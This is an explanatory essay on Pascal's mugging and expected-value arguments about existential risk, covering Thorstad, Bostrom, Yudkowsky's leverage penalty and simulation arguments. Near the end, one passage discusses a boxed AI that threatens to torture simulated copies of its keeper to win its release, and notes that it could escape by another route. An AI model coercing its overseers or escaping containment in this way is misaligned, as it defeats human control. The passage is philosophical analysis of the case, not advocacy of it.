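Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to have 10^16 descendants on Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Bostrom's calculation makes it easy to overlook how hard this is. His paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* appeared in *Ethics* in 2024, and an earlier version is *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023).

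If every century carries the same risk r, humanity's chance of lasting ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. That chance reaches 10^-8 only if r is below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone. On their view, Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point would require making each century about 100,000 times safer.

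Another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord to work out what reducing the risk in a single century would achieve. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and let W be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through this century. It then has v, and it faces the same prospects as before, which are again worth W. So

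W = (1 − r)(v + W), and therefore W = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Getting safely through this century is worth v + W, which works out at v/r. Now suppose you can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. You raise the chance of getting through by fr, so the gain is

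fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. The second reduction is less likely to prevent a catastrophe, but if it does, it saves a longer future. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

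This differs drastically from Bostrom's result. If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20%, his risk reduction of 10^-20 is worth half a billionth of one life.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. *High risk, low reward* considers two kinds of growth. The hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one in the first, and 100^2, or 10,000, times as much in the second. Here is the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth in each case.

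| Risk per century | No growth | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Growth makes a great difference if the future is fairly safe, but very little if it is dangerous. So people who argue that reducing existential risk is important because the risk is high may be undermining their own case. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century doesn't help much either. If the risk starts at 20% per century, the cut is worth only five-ninths of a century.

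Thorstad applies this to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. On their highest estimate of the biological risk, 2% per century, each extra year of life costs about 12 cents. If humanity also faces other dangers that bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per extra year of life.

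He also doubts that people would fill all the available space. One projection he cites is that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. But he points out that digital minds could be programmed to value expansion, and might then come much closer to the maximum than humans would. His point about birth rates is therefore weakest against Bostrom's largest figure, which consists entirely of simulated minds.

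A commenter on *There's a typo in the title of this post*, an EA Forum discussion of Thorstad's work, complained that Thorstad had found no mistakes in the mathematics, only disputable assumptions about how risk and population will change. That is fair, and Thorstad's own model also makes a disputable assumption, that the risk never falls.

### What if the danger passes?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilizations might go through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Those that survive would be much safer afterwards.

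Suppose the risk is 20% this century, but only one in a million in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000,000v, the value of a million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, gains 0.002 × 1,000,000v = 2,000v. With a constant risk of 20%, the same cut would gain 0.01v. Even if there are five dangerous centuries, humanity has a 41% chance (0.8^4) of surviving the other four, so the cut is still worth about 820v. The cut is therefore again worth an astronomical amount if the risk eventually falls far enough and stays low.

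Bostrom gives some reasons to expect the risk of extinction to fall. A disaster on one planet can't wipe out a civilization that has many self-sufficient colonies. A civilization with mature technology also has fewer dangerous inventions left to make, and superintelligent advisers might help it foresee dangers. But colonies give less protection against a danger that can travel between them, such as a hostile AI. Thorstad adds that each generation would have to persuade later ones to keep the risk low, with limited means of monitoring or punishing them. Even one lapse would matter, because a single century with a 10% risk is about as dangerous as 100,000 centuries with a risk of one in a million each.

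*High risk, low reward* concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported. But the hypothesis can dominate an expected-value calculation even if you think it is unlikely. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. Cutting this century's risk by 1% is then worth 0.99 × 0.01v + 0.01 × 2,000v, or about 20v, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% possibility.

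*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a 2025 blog post, replies using Bostrom's numbers. Even if there is only one chance in 10,000 that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48, and lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-20 adds 10^28 expected lives. If there is also only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us off before we achieved it, the gain falls by a factor of 100. That leaves 10^26 lives, still far more than any charity could save today. The post treats the doubts about population in the same way. A 1% chance that people will want to fill the universe divides the gain by another 100.

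A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* also criticizes Thorstad for giving too little weight to uncertainty about his models, and prefers the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work, which allows for uncertainty about r. In Tarsney's model, as Thorstad describes it, humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars to prevent extinction then does more good than spending it on global health if the long-run risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad replies that each new colony might need a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers of its own, which would lower the threshold to about 0.15%.

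Averaging over different possibilities is the right way to calculate an expected value, so the reply to Thorstad succeeds on that point. But it also changes the argument. One reader of *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that the original argument was simply that dangerous technology could prevent a great many people from ever living, so we should make it safer. The revised argument also requires that some powerful technology can remove nearly all other risks, and that our descendants will then choose to be extremely numerous.

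The estimate also has no obvious upper limit. The post goes on to argue that 10^52 is a gross underestimate, because some future technology might double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that could give the expected number of minds hundreds of trillions of digits, which makes the argument look very much like the mugger's.

### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

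Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this resemblance to construct a mugging that doesn't rely on magic. The mugger instead appeals to research on existential risk, and the victim is a descendant of Pascal who also maximizes expected value.

A mugger of this kind might say that he is hungry, and that if you buy him lunch there is one chance in 10^40 that a chain of accidents will save humanity from extinction. If you accept Bostrom's 1% chance of 10^52 lives, buying him lunch is worth an expected 10^50 × 10^-40 = 10^10 lives. You could reply that keeping your money might save humanity too, but his argument only needs the chance to be very slightly higher if you buy him lunch. Doubting his honesty doesn't defeat the argument either, because all he claims about himself is that he is hungry.

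Bostrom's own argument also has the form of a Pascal's mugging. If an action reduces existential risk by 10^-20, and there is a 1% chance that the larger future is possible, the action has a 10^-22 chance of securing that future. When Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger his wallet, he thought he had a 10^-16 chance of getting his reward. Anyone who lets a billion people die to achieve Bostrom's reduction in risk is relying on a probability a million times smaller than Pascal's.

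People who work on existential risk often reply that the risks are not tiny. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, though Bostrom warns that they may not represent other experts. In 2021, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was only 1%. These estimates vary widely and predate today's AI systems, but even 1% is far higher than the probability that a mugger has magical powers.

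However, you may be able to do little about a large risk. In Thorstad's biological example, a $250 billion programme reduces the risk of catastrophe this century from 2% to 1.98%, so it has a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If you contribute $1,000, your share of that chance is slightly less than one in a trillion. The programme would achieve even less on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of the risk, the lowest of which is under two in a million.

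Asking you for $1,000 isn't a mugging just because your contribution is unlikely to make the difference. Imagine a town of 10,000 people with a 20% chance of a flood this winter. If everyone helps to build a wall of sandbags, the chance falls to 10%. Each person reduces the risk by an average of only one in 100,000, but it would be silly to accuse the mayor of mugging them by asking for help. If they all stayed at home because their own contributions were so small, the town would lose the chance to halve its flood risk.

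The mugger's victims can't combine their efforts in this way, because he is no more likely to have magical powers if a million people each give him five dollars than if one person does. Buying the hungry man lunch is closer to paying the mugger than to adding a sandbag, since buying lunch for everyone who asks is not a known way of preventing extinction. Bostrom's 10^-20 reduction in risk could be a small part of a programme that works, like a very small sandbag. At the price in the biological example, it would then cost about a thousandth of a cent. But it could also be the most that all of humanity could achieve, and require sacrificing a billion lives, in which case there would be no larger effort for it to belong to.

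One can also argue for the biological programme without mentioning the distant future. If a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, reducing its probability by one in 5,000 saves 1.6 million of them in expectation, at about $156,000 each. Malaria bed nets cost about $5,000 per life saved, so a donor who cares only about people alive today should probably buy bed nets. A government might still want the programme, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

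The argument must count the vast future again to show that the programme is overwhelmingly more important than bed nets. A million people together may make a real difference to whether humanity survives this century, but if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that physics allows the number of minds to keep doubling, their joint effort can't raise it.

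## Does a claim become less probable as fast as its stakes grow?

A mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number if your credence in his story falls in proportion. Bigger claims are usually harder to believe. You would sooner believe a neighbour who claims to own two cars than one who claims to own two hundred. But the mugger can name numbers that grow extraordinarily fast, and your credence would have to fall just as fast to offset them.

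### How can a short phrase name such a large number?

Yudkowsky's mugger uses a notation called up-arrows, typed here as ^. A single arrow means raising to a power, so 3^3 = 27. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^4 is 3 raised to the power of that number. It has about 3.6 trillion digits.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.
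- 3^^^^3, the mugger's number, is 3^^^(3^^^3).

Yudkowsky compares these numbers with a complexity prior, a standard way of assigning a probability to a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. You write the hypothesis as a computer program and halve its probability for every bit in the program. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe gets a probability of 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

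The mugger's story is less simple than it sounds, because the program has to specify another universe, its laws, and a being who can reach into ours. Suppose that takes a million bits, which makes the prior about 1 in 10^301,030. Specifying 3^^4 victims takes perhaps a hundred more bits, which lowers the probability by a further factor of about 10^30 but multiplies the stakes by a number with 3.6 trillion digits. The expected number of deaths therefore still has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a few more bits turn 3^^4 into the far larger 3^^^^3.

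A claim's stakes can grow faster than its probability shrinks because the prior penalizes long programs but ignores how much time or memory they use. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considers penalizing time and memory as well, but doubts that explanations that need more computing are less likely to be true. Under that penalty, you should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

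The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* manages with much smaller numbers because he asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise he might make, however extravagant, rather than a promise of a particular prize. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). Since that credence stays fixed as the promise grows, an offer of 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days is enough to win the wallet.

Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger didn't object when Pascal lowered his credence for larger sums of money. Pascal could have kept doing so, and given the promise of 10^18 days less than one chance in 10^18.

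Yudkowsky agrees that this number is too small to cause real trouble. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he explains that a complexity prior can offset even a googol (10^100) of lives, because 332 bits are enough to reduce a probability to 10^-100, and describing the mugger's universe surely takes more than that. To offset a googolplex of lives, or 10 raised to the power of a googol, the description would have to be about 3 × 10^100 bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

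Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, whereas Yudkowsky's makes a threat. A policy of ignoring all threats would deal with Yudkowsky's mugger, but *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that it gives Pascal no reason to refuse an offer.

### What if the sum has no answer?

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that under priors of this kind the expected value of an act can be undefined. So even for someone who accepts the arithmetic, it may not favor paying.

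Suppose you give one hypothesis a probability of ½, the next ¼, the next ⅛, and so on forever, and that acting on them would bring you 2, 4, 8 and so on happy days. Each hypothesis adds one day to the expected value, so the total grows without limit. If every second hypothesis instead brings a loss of the same size, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable rule that its surroundings might follow and that fits what it has seen. He also assumes that these probabilities don't shrink too fast, meaning that a computer could calculate a positive minimum for each rule's probability from the rule's description. Complexity priors meet this condition. He proves that if a computer can also calculate how much the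 agent values each outcome, the agent's expected values exist only when there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

The proof uses the fact that some short programs produce very large numbers. The largest number that any of the first n programs in a list produces before stopping grows faster, as n increases, than any function a computer could calculate. But a computer could calculate an upper limit on how improbable each hypothesis is. The payoffs therefore exceed the improbabilities infinitely often, which makes infinitely many terms in the sum at least 1 in size.

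In 2009, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its outcomes can be good and bad without limit, every policy it could follow has an undefined expected value. Expected value then gives the agent no more reason to refuse the mugger than to pay him. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* remarks that you can respond to a mugging by handing over the money, but you have no comparable response to an undefined sum.

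De Blanc admits that his assumption that the agent cares only about its own perceptions is philosophically questionable. He compares it to caring about how your family seems to you instead of about your family. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to someone who worries about simulated strangers she will never observe, though he thinks the argument might extend to such cases. He also mentions that the agent could ignore some computable hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest remedy is to bound utility, which changes the agent's values rather than its probabilities.

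### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different change to the probabilities, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Instead of doubting that a world could contain enormous numbers of people, you doubt that *you* would be the one person who controls what happens to them all. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a world in which one person's choice decides the fate of N others. Let q be your credence that such a world exists.
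2. Those N people can't all have the same power over everyone else, so almost everybody in that world is at the receiving end.
3. Before you look at your own situation, you could be any of them. The chance that you are the one who decides is about 1/N.
4. Your credence that the world exists *and* that you are the one who decides is therefore about q/N.
5. The expected number of lives you would save by paying is q/N × N = q.

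Suppose that q is one in a billion and that you would spend up to $10 million to save a life. If the mugger says that 1,000 lives are at stake, your credence in his story is 10^-9/1,000 = 10^-12, and the expected benefit of paying is 10^-12 × 1,000 = 10^-9 lives. That is worth one cent to you, so paying him five dollars is not worthwhile. If he says 3^^^^3 lives, the expected benefit is still worth one cent.

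Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, and he allows for some shared control. If up to ten people can jointly decide each person's fate, and each fate can be decided ten times over, the probability rises from 1/N to 100/N. The offer is then worth a dollar, which is still less than the mugger wants. The penalty works under the self-sampling rule, but the self-indication rule cancels it by giving extra weight to worlds with more people.

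Yudkowsky thinks the leverage penalty has to work together with the complexity prior. If you used leverage alone and gave a probability of exactly 1/N to any story about N people, you would expect to save one life by paying five dollars, which is a bargain. You would also have to add up the stories about N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on, each contributing one expected life, and the total would have no limit. If longer stories also lose probability for their length, those contributions shrink and the total can converge. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that probabilities stay above some computable minimum. The combined penalty lowers probabilities according to the payoff, and some payoffs are so large that the probabilities fall below any such minimum.

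### Could you ever discover that you have such influence?

Yudkowsky himself raises the main objection to the leverage penalty. Suppose you have just refused to pay a man who offered to save a googolplex lives. He then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. You had given his story less than one chance in a googolplex, so you would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Your eyes take in roughly a million bits a second, or about 3 × 10^15 in a century, so nothing he could show you would be enough.

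The penalty could also lead us to reject good science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and we would determine whether those people ever live by protecting or destroying humanity. A colleague who applied the penalty would have to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

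The trouble arises only with numbers of that size. Yudkowsky uses 10^80 centuries of life as a rough figure for what the reachable universe could support. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, and he puts the prior probability of being among the few who can influence all the rest at around 10^-68. Only about 226 bits of evidence are needed to offset that prior, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more. So the penalty doesn't prevent you from believing that people alive today could affect Bostrom's 10^52 future lives.

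The penalty lets you act on evidence even when a googolplex lives are at stake. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger's story is true. Your credence rises from q/N to 10^9 × q/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from q to 10^9 × q. In the example above, an offer worth one cent is now worth one life, so you should pay. You would pay the same amount if he had named a larger number, because only the strength of his evidence matters.

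Yudkowsky finds this solution "a bit suspicious", because you would be handing over your money under a burning sky while still being more certain that the man is lying than you have ever been of anything. He thinks he would instead conclude that his prior was wrong. If you give something one chance in 10^100 and then see evidence for it at odds of 10^10 to one, one of those two figures is probably wrong, and you shouldn't just settle on 10^-90. The mugger might reply that you should revise your prior now, since you already know how you would react. Yudkowsky answers that only actually seeing the hole in the sky would justify the revision, and he admits that this is not logically coherent. He ends by calling the whole problem "wide-open".

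### What if the stakes aren't people?

Hanson's argument makes a claim less probable as the number of people affected grows, because you might have been any of them. As *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out, this penalty helps much less if the mugger threatens to make a single person suffer 3^^^3 times as intensely. It also does nothing against Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal alone. You could count days instead of people and ask how likely it is that today is the one day that decides 10^18 others, but you can't divide a single moment of extraordinarily intense pain that way.

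Some people may also value things that have no experiences. A collector who wants as many paperclips as possible could never have been a paperclip, so he has no reason of this kind to doubt an offer of 3^^^^3 of them. Yudkowsky suggests counting every point in the network of causes and effects, not only people, since very few points can have a unique influence over an enormous number of others. That would cover the paperclips, but it is much less clear why you should think of yourself as a random draw from a collection of things that mostly can't think.

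One LessWrong user proposed a broader rule: give a low prior to any hypothesis about enormous events that nobody can observe. The rule would apply whether those events involved people, pains or paperclips. It would also count against the view that the universe continues far beyond what telescopes can see, though few physicists would consider that view less likely because those regions can't be observed.

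### Are you probably facing a fake?

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, gets a result like Hanson's without adding a special penalty. A world with enough computing power to hold a googolplex people could also produce a great many pranks, tests and hallucinations. For every person who really controls the fate of a googolplex, there may be vast numbers having exactly the same experience with a lying mugger. If these fakes increase in proportion to N, the chance that yours is genuine is about k/N for some constant k, and N again cancels out of the expected value. Seeing a hole open in the sky doesn't change this chance much, because anyone with that much computing power can easily simulate one.

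Tomasik counts only beings who have your current experiences and decide as you do, so he doesn't need to define a person. But fakes might not be that common. If the beings who control the computers use nearly all their computing power to make people happy and almost none to trick them, most people who meet a mugger like this might be meeting a real one.

He mainly argues against the claim that the far future matters astronomically more than the present. Advanced civilizations may simulate planets like ours at about this stage of history. Most such simulations would probably be short, since simulating a civilization that has a planet-sized computer would require a computer at least that large. If you are in a short simulation, your efforts to shape the next billion years achieve nothing, but you can still help the people and animals around you.

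Suppose that the far future of a real Earth holds 10^30 times as much experience as its next century or two, and that a millionth of that experience takes place in simulations of planets like ours. There are then about 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one. If you are equally likely to be on any of these Earths, real or simulated, your chance of being on a real one is about 10^-24. The expected amount of future experience you can influence therefore falls from 10^30 to 10^6 times that of the next century or two. A larger future wouldn't raise this figure, because it would contain proportionally more simulated Earths.

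Tomasik then multiplies by 10^4, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to control, and by 10^-3, because the effects of actions are hard to predict so far ahead. That makes helping the far future about 10^7 times as valuable as helping now, compared with about 10^31 times without the simulations. He treats these inputs as rough guesses and says that other reasonable ones could favour the short term.

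He does the calculation in two ways. In the first, he applies the self-sampling rule to everyone who believes they are a human on Earth before the settlement of space, and uses causal decision theory, so you are one of these people and your choice affects only your own world. In the second, you count as all of your copies at once, because they all decide whatever you decide. Only the copies on real Earths can affect the far future, but all of them can do good now. This increases your influence on the present without reducing your influence on the future, and the ratio between the two is the same as in the first calculation.

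The two approaches give very different results if you are, say, 99% sure that no such simulations exist. If you think of yourself as one person, the far future keeps nearly all of its original advantage of 10^31. If you think of yourself as choosing for all your copies, there is a 1% chance that, for each copy on a real Earth, 10^24 simulated copies repeat every good deed you do. That raises the expected value of helping now by a factor of 10^22, and the far future's advantage falls to about 10^9. So Tomasik's argument still works under serious doubt about simulations only if you think of yourself as choosing for all your copies.

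### Should you trust a rough estimate?

Large numbers can also dominate more everyday decisions. Some donors multiply together a series of guesses and give to whichever charity comes out highest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors should combine such an estimate with a prior based on how much good similar donations usually do. The weaker the support for the estimate, the closer the final figure should stay to the prior. He also offered this as a solution to Pascal's mugging.

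Suppose the projects you are comparing do 0 units of good on average, and their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone gives you an estimate of X for a new project, but the estimate is so rough that its own standard deviation is also X. The usual formula for combining the two gives an adjusted estimate of

X / (X² + 1).

Here is what happens to some rough estimates, with one more precise estimate for comparison.

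| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 with no better evidence makes the project look a hundred times worse. The adjustment also guards against the optimizer's curse. If you estimate the value of a hundred projects and pick the highest, you will tend to pick one you have overestimated. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's method as a proposed solution to the curse, though Karnofsky didn't mention the curse directly.

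However, this argument depends largely on the bell curve. The curve implies that fewer than one project in 10^23 is worth more than 10 units, so you had all but ruled out a value of 1,000 before you heard the estimate. If one project in 10,000 achieves 1,000 units of good, even a rough estimate of 1,000 deserves some attention. Karnofsky maintains that his basic point doesn't depend on the bell curve, and that it rules out only charities that rely on high stakes in place of evidence, not all charities with very high stakes. That is sensible advice for donors, but the answer to the mugger still depends on how fast the prior falls for huge values.

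A related idea is to allow for mistakes in your own reasoning. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to consider that he may be wrong about his expected utilities. The two discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings.

### Is the rule made to fit the answer?

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give Bostrom's dialogue another sequel. This time Pascal won't state his credence until he knows the prize, so the mugger asks him for a formula that covers every prize. For a promise of x days of bliss, Pascal gives his credence as

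1 / [10^6 × (x + 1,000)].

Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver is about one in a billion for a promise of a single day. For large promises of x days, it falls roughly as 1/x, so no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day to him. He doesn't yet know what the mugger will promise, so he guesses that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2^x, which is ½ for one day, ¼ for two, and so on. Weighting the value of each promise by its chance and adding the results gives about 2 × 10^-9 of a day (the paper prints half that figure), so Pascal keeps his wallet.

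The mugger then calls in his boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise Pascal the same, and each is as likely to deliver as he is. If he promises 100 days, the colleagues bring the expected reward to about 10^23 days. Pascal gives her story only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but the expected reward is still more than 300 years of bliss. When he averages over every possible promise, the 2^x colleagues cancel the 1/2^x, and each of the larger promises adds nearly a millionth of a day. The sum therefore grows without limit, even after it is divided by 1,000 quadrillion.

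So Pascal replaces his formula with

1 / [10^6 × (2^x + 1,000)].

The sum now converges to about 5 × 10^-8 of a day, even if Pascal is certain that the colleagues exist. But it does so only because he expects small promises. Once the mugger names a number of days, x, 2^x colleagues offering x days each are worth about x millionths of a day in total. If the mugger names ten million days, the deal is worth ten happy days to a Pascal who believes in the colleagues. If Pascal doubts that they exist, the mugger only has to name a larger number.

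The mugger complains that Pascal is making up formulas to avoid paying, and Pascal admits that he doesn't know the right formula, only that he wants the sum to converge. Refusing to give any formula seems just as arbitrary, since he is willing to give probabilities for other strange events. Hiller and Hasan instead look for a solution in the possibility that other muggers would reward him for refusing to pay.

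The complaint is only partly fair. Pascal has good reasons to find larger promises less credible. A larger reward is harder to provide, and a liar can promise a large one as easily as a small one. Hiller and Hasan also observe that someone with nearly unlimited powers would have little reason to want Pascal's wallet. These are reasons for his credence to fall as the promised reward grows, but they don't establish whether it should fall as 1/x, as 1/2^x or faster still, and whether he should pay depends on that rate.

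The mugger can't save his argument by insisting that every claim deserves some minimum credence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks whether you could make 3^^^3 statements and expect to be wrong only once. Nobody could, which suggests that you should never be that confident of anything. But you can't give every story a minimum probability. If you gave one chance in a trillion to each of 10^15 stories that contradict one another, your probabilities would add up to 1,000, when they can't exceed 1.

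An EA Forum post, *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It treats refusing to pay as obviously permissible, and argues that the most promising way to justify refusing is to assign much lower probabilities to huge claims. It is reasonable to work backwards from a firm judgement. If a proof ends with 1 = 2, you know that one of its steps is faulty before you find out which. But the judgement that you shouldn't pay doesn't show that the fault lies in the probabilities. It could equally lie in how you add up value, or in the rule that tells you to maximize expected value.

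Choosing a penalty to make the sum converge also makes your beliefs depend on what you want. Suppose a mugger offers to create either 3^^^^3 people or 3^^^^3 paperclips, and a philanthropist and a paperclip collector have the same evidence about him. If each penalizes only the outcomes that would dominate their own calculations, they will disagree about which he can create, just because they want different things. Hanson's version is less open to this objection because it starts from the fact that few people can control the fate of many.

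## Do opposite threats and promises cancel out?

For every superintelligence that would torture you for refusing, you can describe another that would torture you for giving in. A third might send threats only as a test and reward people who ignore them. If the first gives you a reason to comply just by being possible, then the others give you reasons to refuse in the same way.

### From many gods to many machines

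Pascal's critics made this argument long ago. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. The rival to Pascal's God need not be a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests a supreme pleasure machine that gives everyone infinite utility, whatever they believe. It also mentions a "perverse master", from a 1983 work by Martin, who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Defeat, Then a Resurrection*, Duncan writes that perhaps the most common view is that this objection is decisive, but he thinks it needs repair.

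The pleasure machine damages Pascal's argument because it makes the expected value of every option infinite. It doesn't weaken the argument from a finite threat, because rewarding everyone equally adds the same amount to the expected value of each option. Only a being that would treat you differently depending on what you do, such as the perverse master, can offset the threat.

A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post about the boxed AI proposed creating such a rival on purpose. The keeper resolves that if he ever builds a superintelligence, he will have it use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him at the moment of the threat. Copies that refuse to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI has only the computer in its box, perhaps a metre across, so it can't make nearly as many copies.

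Suppose a million copies of the keeper would be tortured for refusing and a trillion would be rewarded with the party for refusing. If the keeper knows that they all exist, his chance of being one of the million is about one in a million. He should refuse unless the torture is at least about a million times as bad as the party is good.

However, he doesn't know that any of these copies exist. Suppose he thinks there is a one in 100 chance that the AI has made its copies, and a one in 1,000 chance that anyone ever makes the others. On the self-indication rule, his odds depend on the expected number of each kind, which is 10^4 for the AI's copies and 10^9 for the others. He is therefore 100,000 times more likely to be a copy who will get a party than one who will be tortured. On the self-sampling rule, his chance of being a copy who will get a party can't exceed one in 1,000, and he is about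 ten times more likely to be one who will be tortured.

Another reader pointed out that the AI could also threaten more copies by committing to torture them later, if it escapes by some other route and gains more computing power. The keeper's situation then resembles Dr. Evil's brain race, and what he should do depends on who is more likely to control the future.

### Why isn't a rough balance enough?

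Suppose 10^52 lives are at stake. You give a probability of 1.000 × 10^-20 to the possibility that complying would save them and refusing would doom them, and 0.999 × 10^-20 to the reverse. The two figures differ by a tenth of one percent, which is far less than the likely error in either. But the expected gain from complying is

(1.000 × 10^-20 − 0.999 × 10^-20) × 10^52 = 10^-23 × 10^52 = 10^29 lives.

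To get this below one life, the two probabilities would have to agree to about 32 significant figures. Nobody can estimate anything that precisely, let alone the motives of a hypothetical superintelligence.

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one critic objected that Yudkowsky was assuming the difference favours paying, when it might favour refusing. Yudkowsky replied that this would cause the same problem. If the difference of 10^29 lives favoured refusing, you should let a gunman kill you and everyone else in your city rather than give a mugger five dollars.

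A rough balance between opposite threats and promises can be enough if your credence falls as the stakes rise. With the leverage penalty discussed in *Pascal's Muggle*, the expected stakes on each side might be a billionth of a life, however many lives the mugger names. A difference of a tenth of one percent between the two sides would then be negligible.

Approximate cancellation can also be enough when the threat concerns only the person being threatened. Suppose the keeper assigns a probability of 1.000 × 10^-6 to being a copy who will suffer a thousand years of torture if he refuses, and 0.999 × 10^-6 to being one who will suffer it if he complies. The difference is 10^-9, so refusing adds about half a minute of torture in expectation. Even if there were enough copies to make him certain that he was one kind or the other, the same ratio between the two probabilities would add only about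 six months, because they can't sum to more than 1.

### When is the balance exact?

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) uses an everyday example to explain how opposite possibilities can cancel exactly. In it, you stop to help an old lady across the road, which delays her, you and the people you both meet by a few seconds. If anyone delayed conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child from the one they would otherwise have conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do will follow from your having stopped, and one of them could be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

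The actual effects won't cancel. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each coin toss moves you one step left or right. After a million tosses you will typically be hundreds of steps from where you began, and you tend to end up further away with more tosses. So helping the old lady probably makes the world much better or much worse in the long run, and you can't tell which.

The expected effects are different. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Let c be your credence in each of the two stories and D the harm the dictator would do. Together they change the expected value of helping by

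c × (−D) + c × D = 0.

This is true however large D is. The two credences are equal because you have exactly the same evidence for each story, so you don't have to estimate c separately for each and risk getting one slightly wrong.

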